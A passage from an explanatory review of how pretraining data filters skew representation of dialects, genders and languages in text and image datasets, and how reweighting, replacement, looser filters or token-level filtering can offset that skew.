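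Part of the wider gap in the dialect result could reflect the filter working as intended on tweets that really were abusive. Filtering raises loss most on text that the classifier labels toxic, and Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. Because the classifier is known to make errors on the dialect, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from abusive tweets. The result for actors is more persuasive, because Wikipedia sentences about people's film careers contain little that anyone would call toxic.

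### Newer counts by gender and identity

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters, including C4's word list and a list of slurs derived from Hatebase, on web text from 2024. They divided the people named in the text by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Mentions removed (%) | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
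|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Slur list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

The first five rows show harm filters, and most of them removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Profanity-check, a classifier that helped clean a corpus called The Pile, removed mentions of Western women more than four times as often as mentions of Western men. But the removal rates are so low that filtering barely changes the balance between women and men. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and even the C4 word list would reduce that only to 21.2%.

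The two quality filters keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to and upvoted. They removed far more text, and more of it was about men. By the same calculation, the OpenWebText filter would raise women's share from 21.5% to 24.7%, an effect roughly ten times as large as the word list's and in the opposite direction. If a developer used both the filter and the word list, women's share could therefore end up higher than on the unfiltered web, though women in the kinds of text that harm filters target would still lose representation.

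These rates probably understate what a word list removes in practice, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the lists to single sentences, whereas C4's builders removed any page that contained a listed word. If a biography contains one listed word, filtering by sentence removes only that sentence, while filtering by page removes every mention of the subject on the page.

In a follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to transgender people and to regions. They report that the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

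The researchers describe the sentences as ones that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so the percentages mainly show which filter did the flagging, not how much each filter would remove from web text in general. If the four filters together flagged 10% of all sentences about transgender people and 20% of those about cisgender people, the word list would remove 7.7% of the first group and 9.7% of the second, and cisgender people would lose the larger share. The 10% and 20% are invented, but the paper gives no real figures. Oddly, the four rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, when they should add up to at least 100% if every sentence had set off at least one filter.

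The other filters don't repeat the pattern. The slur list flagged 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones, because it includes few terms connected with transgender people. The Dolma toxicity classifier flagged 20.5% of the transgender mentions and 23.0% of the cisgender ones. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions, while the slur list flagged 0.2%. I suspect the 99.3% reflects a batch of similar pages, perhaps sexual advertisements, more than a general treatment of the region, because it is so close to 100%.

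Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. But the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails, the classifiers that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs. Obvious cases, on which filters and guardrails agree, are scarcer in this sample than on the web, so 88.5% is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong.

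The students' reasons also show that whether a removal counts as a loss depends on what a developer wants to keep. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. The 22 included an advertisement for call girls, which many developers would want a filter for sexual content to remove.

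### Sixteen filters and one dialect

Most of the newer evidence on dialect concerns quality filters. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, of which 14 judge quality, one identifies the language of a text, and one, the Dolma classifier, detects toxicity. They ran the filters on web texts that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be in African American English, and on an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be White-aligned. Thirteen of the filters, including the Dolma classifier, gave the African American English texts lower average scores, which makes removal more likely.

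A small difference in average score may move almost no texts across a developer's threshold, so average scores don't measure removal rates. The mislabelling also complicates the comparison. In C4, the annotators had found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts above the 80% mark. If the new sample was similar, most of its "African American" texts lacked those features, and the filters may have been giving lower scores to lists of search terms.

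A second test used more reliable sources: transcripts of conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. Low scores may therefore be due more to slang, spelling and swearing than to the dialect's grammar, which is at least as common in natural speech as in lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so their high scores do little to preserve the dialect in a web corpus.

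The choice of sources and quality standards seems to matter more than any word list. African American English made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. That is a 200-fold difference, although the first figure comes from a sample and has a wide margin of error. By comparison, the C4 word list reduced the dialect's share by about a third.

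### Image filters and exclusion amplification

The most detailed audit of images, *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), also studied a quality filter. It examined DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. DataComp's builders first removed images and captions that classifiers flagged as sexual or toxic. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, to measure how well each caption matched its image, and kept the top 30%. The audit covers only this second step, so the safety filter's effect on different groups remains unknown.

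Hong and colleagues repeated the CLIP filtering step on 12.8 million image-caption pairs. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" were filtered out more often than captions with other identity words, much as similar pages had been in C4. CLIP was not built to detect toxicity, so this step can reduce a group's share of the data even when nobody is trying to remove offensive content. An auditor who compares only the raw web with the finished corpus could easily blame the safety filter for losses caused by other steps.

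The researchers introduced the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a group that is already scarce in the raw data also passes the filter less often. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of two groups before filtering and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their pass rates, then the ratio afterwards is

$$\frac{q_A}{q_B}=\frac{p_A}{p_B}\cdot\frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

When group $A$ is smaller and $s_A$ is below $s_B$, both fractions are less than one and filtering widens the gap. Among some 11,000 images with a single face, Amazon's face-recognition software labelled 42% more as male than as female. The images labelled male passed the filter at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher, and afterwards they outnumbered those labelled female by 64%. The female share fell from about 41% to 38%.

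The mix of languages shifts more. English captions made up 35.5% of the raw sample and 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all pairs, which would raise English to about 57% of the filtered data. This is fairly clearly because CLIP learned from English captions and is worse at matching images to text in other languages. Most other languages with relatively high pass rates were also Western European, such as Spanish and Dutch.

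Race fits this pattern less well. Images labelled as White made up 66.8% of the faces, but those labelled as Black and Latino passed more often. Only the Asian group was both smaller than the White group and less likely to pass. Software assigned all these labels based on appearance, and Hong and colleagues warn that such labels are less accurate for some groups than for others. Exclusion amplification doesn't follow from a group's small size, so it has to be checked for in each case.

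### From missing text to a worse model

Most of these audits count removals or compare scores without training a model. Welbl and colleagues connect filtered text to a model's performance on different groups, and OpenAI's paired GLIDE models provide similar evidence for images of men and women. Xu and colleagues also measure models, but they alter them after pretraining.

Whether the counts predict harm depends on the kind of harm. A model may mention a group less often, or it may understand the group's language less well. Counts are direct evidence of the first. If African American English falls from 0.11% to 0.08% of a corpus, a model that matches the corpus will write in it about a quarter less often when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

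The second kind is harder to infer. A model can learn much about a dialect from related varieties, and it may already have enough examples that losing a third of them makes little difference. But the remaining examples may be poor. Annotators agreed that some texts in filtered C4 contained features of African American English, but they thought 51% of those texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect, which a page count would weight the same as a real conversation.

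Loss on held-out text measures understanding better, but it can miss the first kind of harm almost entirely. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that keeps every document with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. The filtered distribution $q(x)$ equals $p(x)s(x)/E[s]$. Since $s(x)$ is at least $\epsilon$ and $E[s]$ is at most one, $q(x)$ is at least $\epsilon\,p(x)$. For a document of $n$ tokens, it follows that

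$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln q(x)\;\le\;-\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x)+\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

If a filter lets through only one in a hundred million documents about female actors, the last term for a 500-token document is 18.4/500, or about 0.04. A model that matched the filtered data perfectly would almost never write about female actors unprompted, yet its loss on text about them would rise by no more than 0.04 per token. The rise is this small because the improbability of the topic adds to the loss once per document, and the per-token loss averages that addition over all 500 tokens.

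The proof concerns filtering a model's outputs, but the team points out that a perfect copy trained on those outputs would behave the same way. Real models are not perfect copies, and one that had seen so few examples would also predict the text itself less well. The bound doesn't apply to an ordinary threshold filter, because its $\epsilon$ is zero. In practice, a large rise in loss for one group is good evidence of harm, but if the rise is small, that is only weak evidence that the group is safe.

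A more decisive experiment would train matched models with and without a filter of ordinary strength, then test both on harmless text by and about each group and on what they write unprompted. The experiment with the mildest DeepMind filter, which removed 15% of pages, comes closest to this.

A model's ability to understand a dialect probably matters more than how often it uses the dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Such users may not mind if a model rarely writes in their dialect, but they still need it to understand what they type.

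## The view that weighting can undo the shift

If a filter has made images of women rarer, a developer can make each remaining image of a woman count for more in training, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. The idea is much older than machine learning. When a survey sample contains too many of some people and too few of others, statisticians give each person in it a weight so that the sample better represents the whole population.

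The same arithmetic works for a filtered corpus if one treats the original data as the population and the surviving items as the sample. A pollster learns little about the people who didn't answer, but a developer can count the removed items because they are still on disk. It is less certain that weights chosen to match the original proportions also restore what a model would have learned from the missing items.

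### Survey weights on one small archive

A hypothetical archive holds 1,000 photographs, 400 of women and 600 of men, with half of each group taken outdoors. A filter meant to remove sexual images wrongly flags many beach pictures. It keeps 80% of the indoor photographs of women, 40% of the outdoor photographs of women, and 90% of the photographs of men in either setting. That leaves 780 photographs, and women's share falls from 40% to 31%.

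Inverse probability weighting, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced in 1952, counts each surviving item by one over its chance of surviving. To estimate the archive's total of some quantity $y$, such as the number of people wearing hats, one adds up

$$\hat{Y}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{survivors}}\frac{y_i}{s(x_i)}$$

A photograph of a woman outdoors has a keep probability of 0.4, so each one kept counts as 2.5 photographs. The 80 that are kept then count as 200, the number before filtering. The method is correct on average because an item is kept with probability $s(x_i)$ and counts as $1/s(x_i)$ items when it is, so its expected weight is one. But the method requires knowing the keep probability of every item, and none can be zero.

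Post-stratification needs only the true sizes of some groups, which a pollster might take from a census. If the developer knows that the archive had 400 women and 600 men, each of the 240 remaining photographs of women gets a weight of 400/240, or 1.67, and each of the 540 photographs of men gets 1.11. The weighted archive has the right number of women but too few women on beaches, because photographs of women get the same weight whether they were taken indoors or outdoors.

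In raking, a statistician adjusts the weights until the totals for several characteristics all match the known population totals, as *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* explains. Suppose the developer knows the totals for gender and for setting (500 indoors and 500 outdoors), but not for each combination of the two. Once the weights match gender, scaling them to match setting moves the total for women from 400 to 389, so the developer repeats the two steps until both sets of totals match.

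| Photographs | Original archive | After the filter | Post-stratified by gender | Raked by gender and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women indoors | 200 | 160 | 267 | 241 |
| Women outdoors | 200 | 80 | 133 | 159 |
| Men indoors | 300 | 270 | 300 | 259 |
| Men outdoors | 300 | 270 | 300 | 341 |

Raking brings the indoor-outdoor split among women closer to the truth but moves the split among men further from it, even though the filter removed men indoors and outdoors at the same rate. In the filtered data, the odds of being indoors are twice as high for women as for men, and raking preserves that ratio. The filter created it, and the separate totals for gender and setting don't contain the information needed to remove it.

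Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, brought such methods into one scheme, which became standard after the pair's journal article of 1992. Calibration starts from some initial weights $d_i$ and looks for new weights $w_i$ that are as close to them as possible while satisfying

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = X$$

Here $x_i$ lists the known characteristics of item $i$, and $X$ lists their totals in the population. The textbook chapter *Incorporating auxiliary information to increase sampling precision* gives the solution as $w_i=d_i\,F(x_i\lambda)$, where the constants $\lambda$ are chosen so that the weighted totals match $X$. The function $F$ depends on the calibration method. Raking uses $F(u)=e^u$, and a simpler linear method uses $F(u)=1+u$. The linear method can produce negative weights, which would push a model away from an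 image during training. Raking avoids this because the exponential is always positive.

### From survey totals to a training loss

Training minimises a model's average loss over its data. On filtered data that average is over $q$, while the developer wants the average over $p$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ turns one into the other:

$$E_p[\ell(x)]=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)=E_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

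So the developer multiplies the loss on each item by the importance weight $p(x)/q(x)$. Since $q(x)=p(x)s(x)/E[s]$, this weight equals $E[s]/s(x)$, which is the inverse probability weight times a constant. *Importance Weighted Generative Networks* (Diesendruck, Elenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the survey method as a special case of importance sampling and uses such weights to train generators on skewed data. One of its examples is a university's collection of face images with too many young adults.

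Large weights make the loss noisier because a few examples dominate the average. For the loss function they study, Diesendruck and colleagues bound the probability that the weighted estimate exceeds the true value by a given amount. The number of examples required for the same guarantee grows with the fourth power of $W+1$, where $W$ is the largest weight, so raising the largest weight from 1 to 4 would require about 39 times as many examples. This is a worst case, and ordinary training probably needs far fewer. Diesendruck and colleagues also propose a more robust estimate, which splits the data into groups, computes the weighted loss in each and takes the median.

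In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out when such weights help a predictive model under what he named covariate shift. In this kind of shift, the inputs, or covariates, become more or less common, but the relation of output to input stays the same, so the weight depends on the input alone. For example, a straight line fitted to the curved relation between age and blood pressure, using a sample of mostly young people, will fit the young well and the old badly. Weighting the few older people more heavily moves the line towards them.

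Given enough data, a model flexible enough to follow the whole curve would not need the weights, because the right answer at each age is the same in both samples. Shimodaira showed that weighting helps when the model can't fit the whole curve, but makes the estimates noisier. As a compromise, he proposed raising the weights to a power between zero and one.

### Why a filter does more than change the inputs

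An image generator takes a caption $c$ as input and produces an image $x$. The theory of covariate shift would apply if a safety filter used only the captions. Such a filter could make "a ceo" rarer without changing which images went with that caption, and a large enough model could still learn the original relation between captions and images.

But OpenAI's filters for violent and sexual content looked only at the image, which is the generator's output. The distribution of images for a given caption then changes too:

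$$q(x\mid c)=p(x\mid c)\,\frac{s(x)}{E[s\mid c]}$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images with the caption "a ceo", of which 700 show men and 300 show women. A filter keeps 95% of the images of men and 70% of the images of women, which leaves 665 and 210, so men's share rises from 70% to 76%. Restoring the caption's original frequency multiplies every image's weight by 1000/875. This gives the equivalent of 760 men and 240 women, so men's share is still 76%. A bigger model would learn that 76% share more accurately, but would not recover the original 70%.

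The full weight has two factors:

$$\frac{p(x,c)}{q(x,c)}=\frac{E[s]}{E[s\mid c]}\times\frac{E[s\mid c]}{s(x)}$$

The first factor restores how often each caption appears. A correction for covariate shift would supply only this factor. The second factor restores the mix of images under a caption, and it is the one that matters for the gender of a chief executive in a generated image.

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A filter evaluates whole documents, so it may remove a harmless opening because of what comes later. Suppose "the virus spreads" is followed by a technical discussion of transmission in 20% of the documents that contain it and by ordinary news in the rest. If a filter removes three quarters of the technical documents and no news, the technical share falls to 5/85, or about 6%. The developer intended part of that change, since some of the removed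 documents were in the target. The rest is collateral shift, which affects what the model predicts after a phrase that is still common in the data.

### Reading the weight from a classifier

Nobody can write down the probability of a photograph, so $p(x)/q(x)$ looks impossible to compute. A classifier can supply it anyway. Mix equal numbers of items from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and train a classifier to estimate the probability $D(x)$ that an item came from the unfiltered one. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier gives

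$$D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A constant corrects for any difference in size between the two samples. In *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) point out that a real classifier is not optimal, so the weights should reduce bias but not eliminate it. They suggest several ways to stabilize the weights, such as rescaling them within each batch or raising them to a power, much as Shimodaira did.

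Grover and colleagues applied their weights to the output of finished generators. They trained the classifier to tell real photographs from generated ones, then gave more weight to generated images that looked real. On a standard set of small photographs, one generator's FID improved from 58.7 to 55.8 and another's from 20.4 to 17.3. A developer can also use the weights to select images. The generator produces a batch, and the user receives one image from it, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. This could in principle correct a filtered model without retraining it, though each image would take several times as much computation.

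With an ordinary threshold filter, however, a perfect classifier produces weights that have no effect. The surviving images all had a keep probability of one, so they all get the same exact weight, $E[s]$, which is 0.95 if the filter removed 5% of the data. The removed images needed more weight, but weighting can't put them back in the training data.

The weights become useful only when the classifier is too weak to find the filter's exact boundary. If it perceives only broad features $\phi$ of an image, such as whether it shows a beach, the best it can do is

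$$w(x)=\frac{p(\phi)}{q(\phi)}=\frac{E[s]}{E[s\mid\phi]}$$

An image's weight then depends on how many similar images the filter kept. This amounts to post-stratification with groups formed by the classifier, and it likewise assumes that the images kept in each group can represent those removed from it. If the filter removed a whole group, there are no images left in it to weight.

### A controlled test on faces

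Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) set the main precedent for the DALL·E 2 weights in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. They started with a large, skewed collection of images and a smaller reference collection with the proportions they wanted. Neither collection needed labels for gender or any other attribute. They trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart and used its estimates to weight each image in the skewed collection. They then trained a generator on both collections, giving every reference image a weight of one.

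The test used photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset. The reference collection was half women and half men, and the skewed one was 90% women, so the correct weights were 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for women and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for men. The classifier had no labels for gender, but its loss was 0.605, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.591. Pure guessing would give a loss of about 0.693.

The team measured bias as the gap between the average gender prediction for generated faces and for reference faces. Importance weighting reduced this gap by an average of 49.3% compared with training on both collections with equal weights. That average covers reference collections from a tenth of the size of the skewed one to the same size. When the skewed collection was 80% women, the reduction was 23.9%. In a test that altered the proportions of both gender and black hair, it was 32.5%. The method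 clearly reduced the skew, but on average it left half or more of it in place. In the result that looked best, a gender classifier labelled 52 of 100 sampled faces as female and 48 as male.

Choi and colleagues also tried giving the generator a label for the collection each image came from, then generating images with the reference label. Weighting beat this simpler method by 25.0% in the test with 90% women but by only 4.4% in the test with two attributes. Training on the reference collection alone produced no recognisable faces.

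The weighted generator's images were slightly worse. The team also expected less variety among the extra faces of the rarer group, because the generator learned them from fewer examples. Giving a small set of men five times the weight produces more men, but they will tend to resemble the men in that set.

This test was easier than correcting for a safety filter in one respect, because the team changed only the proportions of the groups. The men in the skewed collection were the same sort of men as in the reference, whereas a filter for sexual content removes particular images of women that differ from the ones it keeps. But the test also involved a much larger imbalance than the one filtering caused for DALL·E 2. There, the word "woman" became 14% rarer in the dataset's captions, which an average weight of about 1.16 on those images would correct.

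### OpenAI's repair of the DALL·E 2 data

OpenAI's researchers had found the skew by counting words in captions, but they wanted a repair that did not depend on choosing the right words in advance. In their example, the filter left twice as many images of cats as of dogs. Doubling the loss on each dog image restores the balance, because it has the same effect as putting that image in the dataset twice.

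For the real data, they sampled images evenly from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained a classifier to tell which dataset each came from. They used a linear probe on a small version of CLIP, which means the classifier only multiplies each number CLIP gives for an image by a coefficient and adds up the results. They wanted a weak classifier because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule. A linear probe can detect broad categories that the filter affected without determining whether the filter would have removed a given image.

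The weight for each remaining image was

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. For a filter that keeps 95% of images overall, a weight of 4 means it kept about 24% of images like that one, since 0.95 divided by 0.24 is roughly 4.

This method resembles survey practice. A linear probe normally converts its total, $u$, into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$. The weight is then $e^u$, the same form as a raking weight, with CLIP's numbers in place of gender and setting. Raking sets its coefficients so that the weighted totals match the population's exactly, but the probe's coefficients are set to best separate the two datasets, so the totals will match only approximately.

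OpenAI took the model it had already trained on filtered data and trained it further with the weighted loss, rather than training a new model from scratch. On the examples where researchers had noticed a bias, the resulting model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

OpenAI also repeated the caption count, this time adding up the weights of the images whose captions contained each word. For most of the words it checked, weighting shrank the change that the filter had caused. Filtering had made "woman" 14% rarer and "man" 6% rarer. After weighting, "woman" was probably 1% rarer than before filtering, and "man" 1% more common. It is unclear which figure belongs to which word because OpenAI lists "man" first when it reports the weighted figures but keeps the earlier values in the order 14% and 6%, probably because it swapped the words by accident. Either way, both words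 ended up within about 1% of their original frequency, and the ratio of "woman" to "man", which filtering had lowered by 8.5%, ended up within about 2% of its original value.

This is a good result from a fair check. The researchers computed the weights from images alone, so nothing forced the words in the captions back into balance. But they checked only a few words and don't list the ones that improved little or got worse.

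The caption count also measures the data, not the model's output, and the two may differ a great deal. Suppose 75% of the chief executives a generator draws are men, and a filter lowers the ratio of women to men by 8.5% everywhere. Men's share would rise to 76.6%, too small a change to notice in a few samples. Yet OpenAI saw a change from mostly men to almost exclusively men. The filter may have removed a much larger share of women from images of executives than from the dataset as a whole, or the generator may have exaggerated a small imbalance. Either way, restoring the overall frequency of "woman" would not guarantee that the images generated for "a ceo" returned to normal.

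Direct evidence would come from comparing the share of women in many images generated by the unfiltered, filtered and weighted models. OpenAI does not report these shares. Its researchers rechecked examples they had chosen because they seemed biased, and some of those would have looked less extreme in a second batch of images by chance alone. The effect of weighting is also hard to predict from the weights on the training examples, because they can lose their influence on a large network over a long training run.

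The other missing result is whether the weighted model produced more unsafe images. It might have, because the highest weights go to images that resemble the ones the filter removed, including any harmful images it missed. Suppose 1% of a dataset was harmful and the filter missed one in a hundred of those images, leaving a dataset that is about 0.01% harmful. A weight of 4 would raise their effective share to 0.04%, which may not matter. But exact inverse probability weights would multiply their share by nearly 100 and restore the original 1%, because the original distribution included those images. *No Safe Dose* found that image generators respond to the share of unsafe images in training, so the developer can't assume that a few heavily weighted ones are safe.

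OpenAI compared its filtered and unfiltered models on requests for explicit and graphic content and found that filtering helped, but it does not report repeating the comparison after weighting. In the same post, it describes a more thorough test of a different change to the data, the removal of near-duplicate images. It trained two models with identical settings and asked people to compare their output. They slightly preferred the model trained without the duplicates. A similar test of the weights would have been just as useful.

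High weights could also make a model more likely to reproduce training images, if weighting an image by 4 is like including it four times. OpenAI found that its models sometimes reproduced training images, and that these images nearly always had many close copies in the dataset. The risk is probably small at a weight of 4, since the reproduced images had many copies, but a few images may have had much larger weights.

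OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew more men than women as chief executives. In July 2022, shortly after publishing this work, it introduced a separate technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. *Reducing Bias and Improving Safety in DALL·E 2* gives that technique's goal as reflecting the diversity of the world's population, which is a different target from the unfiltered web. For the next model, OpenAI also loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

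### Replacing removed text

The experiments by OpenAI and by Choi's team used images. Text presents an extra difficulty because many text filters are word lists, and a classifier trained on the full text can easily learn the filter's rule. It would then give every surviving document the same weight. To get useful weights, a developer would have to remove the listed terms from the classifier's input, or give it only each document's general topic.

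Replacement is a simpler method that resembles crude post-stratification. The developer decides what share of the corpus a subject should have and, after filtering, adds more harmless documents on that subject until it reaches that share. Including a document twice has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of two.

O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text in two ways. In the main phase, they repeated a little of the filtered web text. Because the repeats were spread across all the remaining text, they did not restore the subjects that had lost the most. In the annealing phase of their weakly filtered model, they instead used documents that had been flagged but that the classifier then cleared.

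Research papers made up about 35% of the documents in the annealing data. In the extreme case, where the word list removed only research papers, filling the gap evenly from the remaining documents would have cut their share to 28%. Targeted replacement avoids most of this loss.

In survey terms, the documents with two or more listed terms formed a group of known size, 9.36% of the annealing data. The classifier removed documents making up 4.96% of the data and left the other 4.40%. If all the replacements came from the remaining documents in this group, each of those would appear 9.36/4.40, or about 2.1, times on average, which is the weight that post-stratification would assign. The group is also a good choice for weighting, because a harmless paper that mentions viral assembly is a closer substitute for a removed paper than a general science article would be.

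Unlike full inverse probability weighting, this method separates harmful documents from harmless ones before restoring the group's size, so it isn't meant to bring back the target. Its safety depends on the classifier, because repeating the cleared documents also repeats any harmful ones the classifier missed. The weakly filtered model's scores on the two biothreat tests give no consistent sign that replacement restored the dangerous knowledge.

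The benefit of replacement is harder to establish. The weakly filtered model lost almost nothing on MMLU, while the strongly filtered one lost 1.7 points. But the weak filter removed only about half as many annealing documents, so the smaller loss may be due to lighter filtering, replacement or both. Separating these effects would require training two models with the same filter, replacing the removed documents with cleared scientific documents in one and ordinary web text in the other.

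In a later online discussion, O'Brien called the choice of replacement text subtle but important, and said that substituting extra general biology for the flagged documents had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He gave no figures for this. He also asked whether Anthropic had tried replacement before one of its employees reported that filtering out chemical and biological weapons material had worked poorly. If he is right, some of the side effects that people attribute to filtering come from a careless choice of replacement text, and a developer could avoid them with almost no extra effort.

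But extra material on general biology can replace only some of what a filter removes. A model trained on twice as much text about cells and genetics may keep its score on a college biology exam while still lacking harmless facts about how a particular virus spreads, and the exam would not detect the gap. Post-stratification had a similar problem in the photograph archive, where it restored the right number of women but left too few of them outdoors.

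## The view that filters should remove less

Some developers would rather remove less data than compensate for the loss afterward by reweighting the remaining documents or adding substitutes. They can loosen the filter, remove smaller pieces of text instead of whole documents, or keep the harmful material and change how the model learns from it. All of these preserve more of the original distribution, but they may also preserve more of what the filter is meant to remove.

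### A looser filter for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI accepted many false positives and then reweighted the remaining images to correct for them. For DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI let more images through its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower filters for the worst material, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. OpenAI reports that this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

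Filters that remove less would plausibly skew the data less. The DALL·E 2 filters lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" in captions by 8.5%. If they had removed half as many occurrences of each word, the ratio would have fallen by about 4%. The improvement from narrower filters could be smaller if women make up an even larger share of graphic sexual images than of borderline ones.

OpenAI gives no figures for the extra data or the reduction in bias. It also changed other things between the two models, including having ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts, so the effect of the looser filter is hard to isolate. In an early trial, images of people tended to show young white women, so women were not underrepresented, though that also depends on what the early users asked for.

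The early version sometimes produced sexualized images from harmless prompts, such as a request for a woman's face with a shocked expression. OpenAI saw this for both sexes but found it most noticeable for women. Extra sexual imagery in the training data may have contributed, though OpenAI did not test this. If the imagery did contribute, loosening the filter would have replaced one harm to women with another.

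Instead, it relied on safeguards outside the training data. ChatGPT refuses some requests, blocklists and classifiers screen the prompts, and another classifier checks the finished image. If that classifier flags an image as sexual, the system can generate a new one while steering away from whatever triggered the flag. On prompts chosen to provoke unintended sexual images, the launched system produced them only 0.7% of the time.

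The image classifier makes mistakes too. During development, OpenAI raised the share of sexual images the classifier caught from 73.5% to 93.9% on one test set, and cut the share of harmless images it wrongly flagged from 22.3% to 10.4% on another. But a mistake at this stage blocks one picture without changing what the model has learned, and OpenAI can adjust the classifier without retraining the generator. This approach only works if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out.

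### Removing tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to keep language models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology and everything else. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to show dangerous capabilities.

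Medical text was spread thinly across their corpus of educational web pages, and about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, removing them would discard non-medical text amounting to about 9% of the corpus. It would also leave medical passages in the documents that weren't flagged.

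Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each responding to a recognisable kind of text. They selected 600 features that respond to medical content and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed weaker signs of medical content, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this tool over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels.

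They then tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but gets no training in predicting it:

$$L=-\sum_i m_i\,\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The text before each token, $x_{<i}$, stays complete, so sentences remain coherent, but the model may still learn something about medicine from context. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the word never appears in the model's input. This removes more of the medical content but leaves gaps in the text.

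Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter by varying the classifiers' thresholds so that they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and training a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They wanted the models to have a high loss on medical papers and a low loss on biology papers. For the same loss on medicine, the token filter consistently gave a lower loss on biology. This is the best evidence that finer filtering reduces collateral shift, because it compares filters that suppress the target equally.

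At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused a compute slowdown of about 30-fold on medicine, and token removal caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

The gap between 30 and 7,000 exaggerates the difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 30-fold slowdown would raise loss by about 19% and a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise it by about 56%. The 7,000-fold figure probably also depends on extrapolation. When developers increase the data in step with the model, compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, so one seven-thousandth of the compute would train a model with about 22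 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million.

On multiple-choice medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects, but the document-filtered model did about as well as the token-filtered one on all these harmless subjects. At this scale, the exam results show that token filtering removed more of the targeted knowledge than document filtering did, but not that it preserved more harmless knowledge.

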